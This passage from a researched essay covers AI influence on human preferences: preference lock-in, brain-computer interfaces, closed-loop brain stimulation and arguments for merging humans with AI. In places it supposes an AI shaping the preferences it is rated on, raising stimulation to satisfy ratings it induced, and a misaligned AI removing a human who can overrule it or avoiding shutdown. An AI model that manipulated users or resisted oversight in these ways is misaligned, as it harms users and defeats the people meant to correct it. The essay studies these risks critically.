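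Kanwal and Tran's response is to limit the amount of influence as well as the method. They compare the preferences a user would be expected to have under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here d measures the distance between the two expected states of mind, E_π[θ_t] and E_π₀[θ_t]. One limit applies to Δ at any single time and another to its sum over the whole period. The baseline can be life without AI or an alternative, such as a human tutor in the case of a teaching program. They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. Limits on the amount of change also don't distinguish good influence from bad. A limit strict enough to stop the light content would stop the concerts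 too, since both change the woman equally.

It might be safer to require that people can go back. Reversibility gives some protection against mistakes without requiring anyone to judge in advance whether the new values are better. But the woman could return to serious content at any time and doesn't, because she no longer wants to. The test is also too strict for some of the changes people value most. Nobody can undo becoming a parent, and a child who has learned to read can't go back to seeing letters as just shapes.

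These tests fail in different cases, so they are more useful together as warning signs than any one would be as a definition. A change is probably legitimate if the person agreed to it, could have stopped it, understood it while it was happening and still endorses it years later. Changes that fail all four tests probably aren't legitimate, and many will fall in between. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people, such as parents and teachers, routinely manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

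### Models that learn from people who learn from models

An AI can also change the people whose opinions its developers use to train the next version. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI's annotations and later confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. The doctors' agreement partly reflects what the AI taught them, so it is weaker evidence that the AI is right than it appears.

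*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this loop could eventually leave a whole population with false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. Its mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each person makes noisy measurements, tells the AI their current belief, receives the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs, and updates. People treat the summary as new evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

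The result depends on how much each side trusts the other. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as they give their own. One trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but if it is more than 1, nobody does, however many measurements they make. For example, with 100 people and weights of 0.1 and 0.12, the number is 1.2, so ten round trips multiply the recycled confidence by about 6. New measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh it.

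The formula implies that a widely shared model is riskier than a private one. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to cause lock-in. With one person and one assistant, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one of them must give the other's opinion more weight than its own. More users don't make lock-in inevitable, though. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, as when readers give less weight to a huge poll than to a talk with a few friends.

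In this model, people never talk to one another, and the AI gets all its information from them. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion would work against lock-in, but leave open how strongly. The model also concerns a number with a true value. Moral values may have no equivalent, in which case no measurements would correct people's views even if the feedback loop were weak.

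Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on subjects such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four subjects, the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the loop can work through language as well as numbers, but the simulation is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated people were copies of one model that had been told how far to trust the authority.

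Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. After removing apparently automated use, they measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. If the loop were the main influence, variety should have fallen in both groups.

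They then looked at the dates when the service switched to a new model version. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on such a date would suggest that the new version had caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

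A new version of a chatbot might narrow what people write about because it behaves differently, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Variety of concepts is also a poor measure of variety of opinion. Two users who argue opposite sides of a question mention much the same concepts, and people who agree about everything could still discuss a wide range of subjects. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why variety dropped. They think AI companies are well placed to find out, because they could run randomised experiments on their own chatbots.

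The mathematical model also suggests a partial remedy. Lock-in happens because the AI and its users count the same opinions repeatedly, so a developer could give less weight to feedback on a question from people who had already asked the AI about it. This would be fairly easy while many people still formed their opinions without AI, but harder as AI spread, because a user who had never asked the AI might have got her opinion from a friend who had.

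## Brain-computer interfaces and control over action

An AI can also change what a person does without changing what he wants. The paralysed man in the opening example wants the cup throughout, but the software in his brain-computer interface (BCI) uses a prediction to complete the movement. If the prediction is wrong, the arm does something he never chose.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) that reads brain activity can misrepresent its user's intention, while one that stimulates the brain, usually with electrical pulses, can change that intention.

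### From neural activity to words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how one man, Casey, used an implanted interface at home for nearly two years. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and he can no longer move his limbs or speak clearly. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech.

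When Casey tries to speak, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 20 milliseconds, software reduces the recording to 512 numbers, two for each electrode. A neural network turns those numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English. It learned this from sentences whose text was known because Casey had either read them off a screen or confirmed them afterwards.

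Sounds alone are often ambiguous, so language models find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as Casey tries to speak. When he finishes, a large language model picks from the best candidate sentences, and a synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness can read the sentence aloud. Casey can correct the sentence, and he rates its accuracy. The system adds the sentences he confirms to its training data, which helps it adapt as the signals drift.

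He can also move a cursor by imagining hand movements. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with six or seven when he typed with a head-controlled mouse or spoke through an expert interpreter. His carers still had to connect the equipment every day, which took about 20 minutes.

### Where a guess can replace an intention

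The language-model step follows roughly this rule:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right measures how well the brain signals fit a sentence, and the second measures how common such a sentence is. Suppose a man who builds model ships tries to say "bring me the boat". His signals fit "boat" three times as well as "coat", but the language model rates "coat" as ten times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds are ten to three in favour of "coat", so the interface produces "bring me the coat", in fluent English and in his own voice. People who want to say unusual things are the most likely to be misinterpreted in this way.

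Listeners can't always hear when an output is wrong, whereas errors from older speech aids tended to sound like errors. For example, Casey rated the output "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as simply incorrect, but it could pass for a vague remark in a meeting.

Of his 183,060 sentences, 53.3 per cent came out exactly right and he corrected another 12.9 per cent. He rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct and left them uncorrected. The remaining 7.7 per cent, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong. These ratings are fairly trustworthy because the researchers had asked him to be strict enough to distinguish "cat" from "cats".

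Card and colleagues acknowledge that decoding is less accurate in free conversation than in prompted tests. When Casey silently mouthed sentences shown on a screen, 96.5 per cent of words were decoded correctly. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 68 per cent of sentences of his average length (just under 11 words) would be entirely correct, compared with 53 per cent at home. Late in the study, a new decoder raised accuracy on prompted sentences to 99.2 per cent, but most of the home sentences predate it.

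Casey knows what he meant to say and can read what came out, so he can catch an error. But he doesn't always find it worth the effort to correct one, and doing so while somebody waits for an answer is also socially awkward.

### Neuralink's results and what they leave open for healthy people

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported faster cursor control in autumn 2026. One trial participant reached 11.32 bits per second, according to Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*. A common way to calculate such a figure uses a grid on which one tile at a time lights up as the target:

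bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of tiles. Casey managed 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 196 tiles, or one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. On the same grid, 11.32 bits per second would mean about three correct selections every two seconds. Laboratories use different tasks, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse.

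Neuralink attributes part of the progress to a model trained on over 50,000 hours of neural recordings. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that the company gathered the recordings from trial participants over more than two years, mostly without labels for what the person was trying to do. Finding stable patterns in so much data made the decoders last longer, and some users went from ten minutes of calibration a day to ten minutes a week. An earlier academic model, *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, used 2,000 hours of recordings from monkeys and people.

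In speech, another Neuralink participant, who has ALS, reached 75 words a minute in the first week with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). That is faster than Casey and less accurate than his prompted tests, but Neuralink hasn't said what the task was.

One development that matters more for control is a mode Neuralink showed in which the cursor jumps straight to the object the user seems to want, without the user steering it. On a test grid, every tile is equally likely to be the target, so the software can't guess from habit. On an ordinary screen, it could learn that people nearly always press "accept" and become more likely to select that button.

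Neuralink has also reported a prototype link to Grok, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI. Such an agent could work with very little input from its user. Picking one of 16 suggested replies to an email takes 4 bits of information, while writing a 50-word reply takes about 300, if English carries about one bit per letter, as the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated. The user who picks a reply has authorised it but supplied little more than 1 per cent of its content. The same is true of anyone who taps a suggested reply on a phone, without an implant.

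All these implant users are patients. Neuralink's speech study, for instance, plans to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate. Their alternative is a slow aid or silence, so even an error-prone implant can help them greatly. But a healthy person can already speak at around 150 words a minute. Only Neuralink's cursor record beats an ordinary hand, and the person who set it wasn't also using their motor cortex to move a hand at the time. Nobody has shown that an implant helps healthy people to think better or to supervise an AI, which some proposals to merge with AI for safety would require.

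Studies of healthy volunteers have mostly avoided surgery. Meta trained a decoder called Brain2Qwerty v2, which includes a language model fine-tuned on brain data, on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers who each typed for ten hours in a brain scanner. The decoder could recover some of what the volunteers typed from their brain activity, but it gave them no new ability because they were already typing with their hands.

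### Sharing control with a copilot

Signals recorded through the skull are much weaker than those from an implant, which makes help from an AI more valuable. Lee, Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such help in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Participants wore a cap of electrodes while they moved a cursor to targets and used a robotic arm to move blocks around a table. A decoder turned their brain signals into movement, and an AI copilot inferred their goal and helped them reach it.

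Lee and colleagues report that, with an AI copilot, the participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes how he moved four blocks with the copilot's help.

By subtraction, about 74 per cent of his hits with the cursor depended on the copilot (1 − 1/3.9), but that figure doesn't measure the copilot's share of the work. With eight equally likely targets and no brain signal, a copilot would choose the right one an eighth of the time, so his weak signal may still supply the essential information about which target he wants. For the arm task, subtraction attributes all of the success to the copilot, which is clearly wrong because he decided where the blocks should go. A better measure would be to feed the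 copilot random signals instead of his and count how many targets it still hits.

Designers can share control in several ways. In one, a brain signal only triggers a movement that the machine then performs by itself. In another, the two are blended continuously:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × AI's command

Here α is the AI's share of control over the arm. Suppose the man wants his phone, which is on the left, but the AI predicts that he wants the cup on the right. If both commands are at full strength, the arm moves slowly left when α is 0.4. When α is 0.8, it moves right however hard he tries to move it left. He can be sure of overruling the AI only if α is below one half, but the arm may well perform better on average with a higher α, because the AI's command is steadier than his.

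*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, yet users preferred to have more control. Steering by thought is tiring, however, which makes autonomy attractive. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system that lets users switch between direct control and naming a goal, and says that more autonomy can reduce their workload without loss of accuracy. A user could steer directly early in the day and name goals later. This arrangement seems sensible as long as the user decides when to switch.

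### Can users tell whose action it was?

People normally know whether they moved their own arm. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, and it comes partly from comparing what a person intended with what they then sense. A paralysed BCI user can't feel the limb move and has to rely mostly on sight.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues altered the cursor movements shown to people controlling a cursor through a BCI. When the display departed from the decoded signal, people usually felt less in control. But when the computer corrected a badly controlled movement, people could take credit for the correction and feel more in control, and the feeling could grow with the size of the correction.

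In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar and colleagues, 2021), participants moved a robotic hand by imagining movements. The lack of bodily sensation didn't seem to reduce their sense of agency, but poor control did. *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (Serino and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a single paralysed man with an implant, activity in the motor cortex reflected whether he felt that an action was his own. A device might one day use such a signal to detect when its help has become unwelcome.

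So a user can judge well whether an outcome was wrong, but is poor at judging whether he or the machine produced a correct one. This is harmless when he had a definite goal, such as the cup, but more of a problem when his intention is still vague. If he has only half decided how to answer an angry email and the software offers a finished sentence, he has nothing precise to compare it with. The experiments used simple movements, and it is not yet known whether people also take credit for a machine's words and decisions under these conditions.

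### Deep brain stimulation and the self

Most of what researchers know about devices that act on the brain comes from deep brain stimulation, a treatment mainly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or depression. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a unit under the skin sends electrical pulses to them.

Some patients have felt estranged from themselves after receiving brain stimulators. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's for *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*. Many had trouble with their marriages, their work or their sense of who they were, even though they moved far better. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering and colleagues, 2017) describes a man with a stimulator for depression who began to wonder whether a tactless remark came from the device, his illness or himself.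 He said that "it blurs to the point where" he was not sure who he was.

By contrast, some of the OCD patients interviewed for *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan et al., 2017) felt that their treatment had given them back a self that the illness had hidden.

Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes a patient's personality. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found that the ethical debate had grown much faster than the evidence, which consisted largely of single cases and a few first-hand studies. The cases also have competing explanations. Doctors often reduce a Parkinson's patient's medication after surgery, and those drugs affect mood and impulse control. The disease also keeps progressing, and someone who has been an invalid for ten years may find a sudden recovery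 disorienting, whatever caused it. The criticism is a good reason to distrust any general claim about frequency, but it doesn't refute the individual cases, particularly those in which a change appears when doctors switch the device on and disappears when they switch it off.

Leentjens and colleagues described such a case in 2004. Brain stimulation relieved a Dutch man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and no setting or drug gave him the relief without the mania. With the device off, he was bedridden but could think clearly. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

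### When the device adjusts itself

The Dutch doctors could ask their question because they could turn the stimulator off and trusted the man's judgment when it was off. Older stimulators send the same pulses until a doctor changes the setting. In a closed-loop device, software reads brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in response, many times a day, without anyone asking the patient. Parkinson's patients already use such devices, and researchers have tried them for depression.

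This is fairly safe for a tremor, because the patient and everyone around him can see whether his hand shakes. It is less safe for mood, because the patient judges the device while in the brain state it is meant to produce.

Suppose a company compares two settings of a brain-computer interface by asking patients to rate their lives out of ten. Setting A improves a woman's life from 3 to 7 and doesn't affect her judgment. Setting B improves it only to 5, but also makes her contented enough to add 3 points to any rating she gives. She rates A at 7 and B at 8. Software that learns from her ratings, or from a brain signal that tracks contentment, will select B. Nobody has lied to her, and she would sincerely defend the choice.

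This is a physical version of the general problem of an AI that can change the preferences it serves. A chatbot has to influence its user through words, which she can doubt, ignore or show to a friend, whereas pulses to her brain contain no claims for her to dispute.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a simple form of this problem. A patient's mood rose with the voltage of his deep brain stimulation, and he asked to go home on a setting a little higher than his treatment needed. His doctor refused. A closed-loop device that took the patient's request as its target would have raised the voltage.

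Asking the patient again with the stimulation off, as the Dutch doctors did, is a less reliable safeguard when the patient is depressed, because the depression returns and distorts her judgment too. It would help to collect reports from family members and records of what the patient does, and to switch randomly between settings without telling her which is active. All of these checks take time and attention, and a company that sells the device has little reason to pay for them if its customers say they are happy.

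### A duty of loyalty for devices

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that the law treat AI models that read and act on brain signals as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, has power over someone who can't easily check how they use it, and so owes that person loyalty, care and confidentiality. They argue that BCI users are in a weaker position than clients or patients, because they can't observe how a model interprets their signals. Existing privacy law mostly governs who gets the data, and offers little protection against a device that nudges its user.

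The main worry about brain-computer interfaces is that they could influence users' actions quickly and secretly. A system that can detect the preparation of a movement before its user is aware of deciding could steer the choice within milliseconds, for example to benefit an advertiser. The concern extends beyond hospitals to consumer devices. Two sleep headbands already on sale, from FRENZ and Elemind, monitor brain waves and respond with sounds.

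For an implant like Casey's, a duty of loyalty would forbid the maker from favouring a sponsor's brand name when two words were equally likely. A duty of care might require the maker to mark words that came mainly from the language model. A duty of confidentiality would cover the recordings of brain activity. Casey already has a privacy mode that stops the system from saving these recordings. A company with 50,000 hours of other people's brain activity would need clear rules on what it may use the data to train.

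Bhattacharjee and colleagues want developers to build the duties into the technology through training and what they call a guardian model, and they want legislation, oversight bodies and changes in corporate governance to support this. They concede that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts and need a cooperative user and a lot of training data, so the most alarming uses are forecasts.

The proposal deals best with a conflict between the user and the company. It seems harder for a regulator to enforce, because a user who can't tell her own actions from the machine's will rarely know that she has grounds to complain. An enforceable version would probably need a log of every intervention, open to an outside auditor. A guardian model could do some of the checking, but somebody would have to verify that model too.

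Loyalty also needs a definite person to be loyal to. A lawyer whose client keeps changing his mind can follow the latest instruction because the lawyer didn't cause the change, but a stimulator may have caused it. The woman on setting B wants to stay on it. A device that obeyed her would be loyal to a preference it had created, but one that overruled her would be deciding for her what a good life is. Doctors make such decisions too, but they make them slowly and can consult colleagues, and their patients can go elsewhere.

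## Whether merging with AI removes the alignment problem

A device can owe its user a duty of loyalty only if the two are separate parties. Some technologists want to merge them, arguing that if humans become the AI, there will be no separate system left to align.

### The argument in steps

In interviews for Tim Urban's 2017 Wait But Why article, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, Elon Musk explained why he founded Neuralink. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence and thought it would be more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them. He thought slow communication, such as typing with two thumbs, kept it separate. He believed a fast interface could make AI a third layer of the brain, alongside the limbic system, which produces emotions and urges, and the cortex, which does most of our thinking.

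Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in *The Merge* (2017). He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. He thought people could merge with AI through electrodes or by becoming close friends with a chatbot, and that phones and social media had already started the process. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he still expected the merge to happen slowly.

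The argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than people, and nobody will prevent it.
2. Such an AI is dangerous because it is separate from people and may have aims that conflict with theirs.
3. Slow communication is the main thing that keeps people and AI separate.
4. A fast enough interface would therefore make the AI part of the person.
5. A part of a person shares that person's aims.
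6. A merged AI therefore has no conflicting aims, and there is nothing left to align.

Musk and Altman were more cautious than this. Musk told Urban that merging wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct". Neither stated the fifth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The plan also depends on timing, since Musk wanted the interface to be ready before superintelligence. In 2017 he thought healthy people could be using one in eight to ten years, but nearly ten years later, the people with implants are still patients.

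Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to build a different kind of interface. The company raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* (2026). It hopes to detect neural activity with ultrasound instead of electrodes pushed into brain tissue, using proteins to strengthen the signal from neurons. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain, compared with a few millimetres for the most ambitious implants, and it might also be able to change neural activity. Getting the proteins into the neurons would probably require gene therapy, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. The founders expect the work to take many years.

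They present it mainly as a way to get more out of AI, rather than as protection from it. Alex Blania, another co-founder, wants a device that makes people more creative and makes powerful AI meaningful to them. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) adds that AI would help the interface interpret its user's intent from limited and noisy signals. The interface would then contain an AI that has to interpret its user's wishes correctly, which is itself an alignment problem.

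### Enhancement, brain data and fusion

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav repeats a distinction between three proposals that people often confuse: making humans more capable, using brain data to help align AI, and merging humans with AI.

Brain implants might let someone hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, or send a colleague a complicated idea without explaining it. Smarter people might supervise AI better. But the researchers who make AI more powerful could get the same implants, so niplav expects no net gain in safety unless the implants also make people wiser or safety researchers get them first.

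Many supposed enhancements might also turn out to be tools. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, illustrate the difference between an enhancement and a tool with a calculator, which gives its user the right answer without making her any better at arithmetic. An implant that silently passed her questions to a chatbot would likewise be a tool, because she would get answers sooner but be no better at judging them.

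The second proposal leaves people and AI separate. Developers mostly learn what people want from their words and ratings, which leave a lot out. If a woman rates a joke 7 out of 10, her rating doesn't show that she found it funny but slightly cruel, whereas a brain recording might show both reactions. Alignment researchers have suggested adding such signals to ratings, training models to imitate brain activity as well as text so that they reason more like humans, and using recordings to narrow down which values explain a person's choices. These methods only require reading the brain, and devices worn on the head might be good enough for the first experiments.

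Somebody would still have to work out what each signal means, probably by asking people how they feel, so mistakes in their answers could carry over into the interpretation. A more detailed questionnaire might capture much of the same information at far lower cost. The brain may not store what people ultimately want separately from their habits and plans, so researchers may not find a distinct record of a person's values. Even a perfect recording of the woman's approval would not settle what an AI should do if it can change what she approves of. Brain data could make preferences easier to discover, which is worth testing, but that is a much smaller claim than the one in the merger argument.

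niplav looked for a clear account of how merging humans with AI would make AI safe and didn't find one. The most promising design in niplav's essay uses human thought in place of the parts of an AI system that are most likely to go wrong. For example, a person with an implant might do all the long-term planning and leave only short-term tasks to the machine. An AI that can't make long-term plans is less able to plot against anyone. But this design gets its safety by limiting the AI, and a rival who let the AI do its own planning would probably get more done.

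### Ten bits per second

The bandwidth premise assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that they don't. They measure behaviour by how many bits of information a person's choices contain, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a very good typist, who writes 120 words a minute, the rate is:

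2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

Only choices that affect the task count, so it makes no difference how hard the typist hits the keys.

Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting to turn it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Other estimates range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

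Human senses take in about a billion bits per second, but Zheng and Meister expect Musk to communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, even with an implant. For that reason, they suggest he use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record for cursor control so far is 11.32 bits per second, which is close to their prediction.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, objects in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that people care about experience as well as decisions, and that reading about the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it. He adds that a device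 must record the brain in detail to extract even a simple decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. Angle has a commercial interest, but both points seem right. They are good reasons to build better prostheses, though neither is evidence that a person could direct an AI any faster.

Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every measurement comes from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that nobody has measured. He doubts that this stream could be thousands of times faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain pace.

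A better reply from defenders of merging is that AI could exchange information with the brain as parts of the brain do with each other, without a deliberate choice at every step. Musk's comparison with the cortex and limbic system suggests this kind of connection, which would bypass the slow, conscious part of the mind.

A brain decoder might bypass a person's decisions by picking up a word they considered and rejected, or a movement they were about to cancel. Jiang argues that such a signal becomes the person's own expression only when they select and confirm it, and confirming takes time. When Urban asked whether everyone would be able to read his thoughts, Musk relied on the same step, replying that nothing would be sent unless the user willed it.

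Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses the limit in a simple model:

genuine consent = g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ), because F ≤ Φ

Φ is the brain's capacity to process information, F is the flow of information between brain and machine, and g rises with both. The brain has to handle the flow, so F can't exceed Φ. The machine's power doesn't appear in the formula, so a more powerful machine can't raise the ceiling. This result follows almost directly from Kitamura's assumption that consent has to happen in the brain. Anyone who regards the machine as part of the person would reject that assumption.

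Slow communication doesn't prevent control, provided that the machine fills in the details as the person would want. Someone in a robotic exoskeleton, for example, could ask for a drink in three words and let the machine work out the movements. But a machine that reliably fills in the details this way is already aligned, and the person could give it the same instructions by voice.

### What a faster connection would change

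A person at a keyboard can already correct an AI's answers, inspect its workings and give it new instructions. According to niplav, most proposals for merging would only let people do these things faster, which doesn't help much if nobody knows which corrections would make the AI safe.

AI could also soon outpace any fixed speed-up in human supervision. Suppose an interface made people ten times faster at supervising AI, while AI itself became twice as fast every year. The advantage would last a little over three years (2^3.3 ≈ 10). A thousandfold improvement would last about ten years (2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000). Defenders of merging can fairly say that ten extra years might be enough to solve the alignment problem by other means, but on Zheng and Meister's evidence a thousandfold improvement is very unlikely.

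A human working with an AI would eventually slow the pair down. Suppose a job takes the AI an hour to do and the human another hour to check. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the pair still needs just over an hour, but the AI alone needs 36 seconds. A company that removed the human could do about a hundred times as much work, so even people with perfectly loyal AI partners might lose out to companies that used AI alone.

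A misaligned AI would have a reason to remove a human who can overrule it, just as it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Merging would connect the AI directly to that human's brain.

This is most dangerous if the interface can write to the brain as well as read it. People have a lot of practice resisting spoken persuasion, but niplav doubts that the brain has any comparable defence against interference with its neurons. Urban writes enthusiastically about merging but concedes that a hacker might change someone's vote without their knowing. A read-only device would avoid direct interference, although an AI could still mislead its user through what it displayed. The merger would also be one-sided, and Musk's third layer of the brain needs information to flow in both directions.

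Collecting these arguments made niplav slightly more favourable to the research, by a factor of about 1.5, but not enough to prefer it to other alignment work. Musk's own defence was to ask which other direction anyone would choose. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues similarly that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without some fusion with machines, and that the limits needed to avoid this would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. These drawbacks of the alternatives are a serious reason to want merging to work, but they are not evidence that it would.

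### Parts of a person can disagree

The fifth premise, that a part of a person shares the person's aims, is false even without AI. In a counterexample from Urban's essay, a man is eating his ninth sweet in a row because his limbic system responds as if sugar were scarce, while his prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, works to restrain him. Both have been parts of him since birth, yet his limbic system is making him do something he will regret.

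A merged AI could be harder to resist than a craving. niplav points out that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent planner than the cortex, so we can learn little from their relationship about living with a part that is. The AI's influence could also be harder to notice. In Urban's account, users would experience its solutions as their own, but that feeling doesn't show that the solutions serve their interests. People using brain-computer interfaces already take credit for some of the computer's corrections.

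Altman wanted a team whose members all care about one another's well-being. That care would make the team safe, but getting an AI to care is the alignment problem, whether or not the AI has joined the team.

### Otto's notebook and the company's chatbot

Altman's other way to merge, through friendship with a chatbot, needs no surgery. It has some support from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include objects outside the body.

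Clark and Chalmers imagined two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he learns, so he looks up the address. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, since his notebook plays the same role for him, and that it shouldn't matter that the information was outside his skull.

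They didn't want every library book to count as part of its reader's mind, so they listed four features that make the notebook special.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| He consults it whenever it is relevant | Yes | True of some users |
| He can get the information easily | Yes | Yes, as long as the company provides the service |
| He automatically trusts what he finds | Yes | Many users do, often unwisely |
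| The information is there because he once accepted it | Yes | Only for things he told it to remember |

When a chatbot produces an answer its user has never seen, it clearly fails the fourth test, because the user can't have already consciously accepted that answer. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this test was necessary, because people can also acquire memories without consciously accepting them. Without this test, a chatbot could count as part of a heavy user's mind.

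But Otto's notebook has no aims and stays as he left it. If somebody changed 53rd Street to 51st while he slept, they would be tampering with his memory. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, train it to keep people talking, or close a user's account. If the chatbot is part of the user's mind, each of these actions alters that mind. The extended mind thesis is therefore a good argument for giving users a say over updates, but it gives them no reason to think that the chatbot is aligned with their interests.

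Clark is hopeful about generative AI. In *Extending minds with generative AI* (2025), he argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and gives the example of Go, where people played more originally after programs surpassed them. He also wants people to become better at judging what to trust and when. This advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the third feature in the table, because a user who checks a chatbot's answers carefully is treating it as an outside source. The safest way to use a chatbot therefore makes it least like Otto's notebook.

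### The person and the AI as one unit

Gutoreva and colleagues regard AI as "part of self" and want developers to align the human-AI pair. Under their method, cognitive co-regulation, people would set goals and make value judgments, the AI would find patterns and explore possibilities, and each would constrain the other. To keep people capable, the AI would have to justify its answers, admit uncertainty and show a variety of sources.

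Gutoreva and colleagues base part of their case on "System 0", a proposal by Chiriatti and colleagues. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. System 0 is the AI that filters information before either begins. For example, a news app might choose ten articles from ten thousand, and its user can reason carefully about those ten without learning what she missed. Gutoreva and colleagues accept that System 0 is a theory without direct experimental support, but they think conventional oversight can't work at this level. That seems too pessimistic, because an auditor could compare the ten articles the user saw with the 9,990 she didn't.

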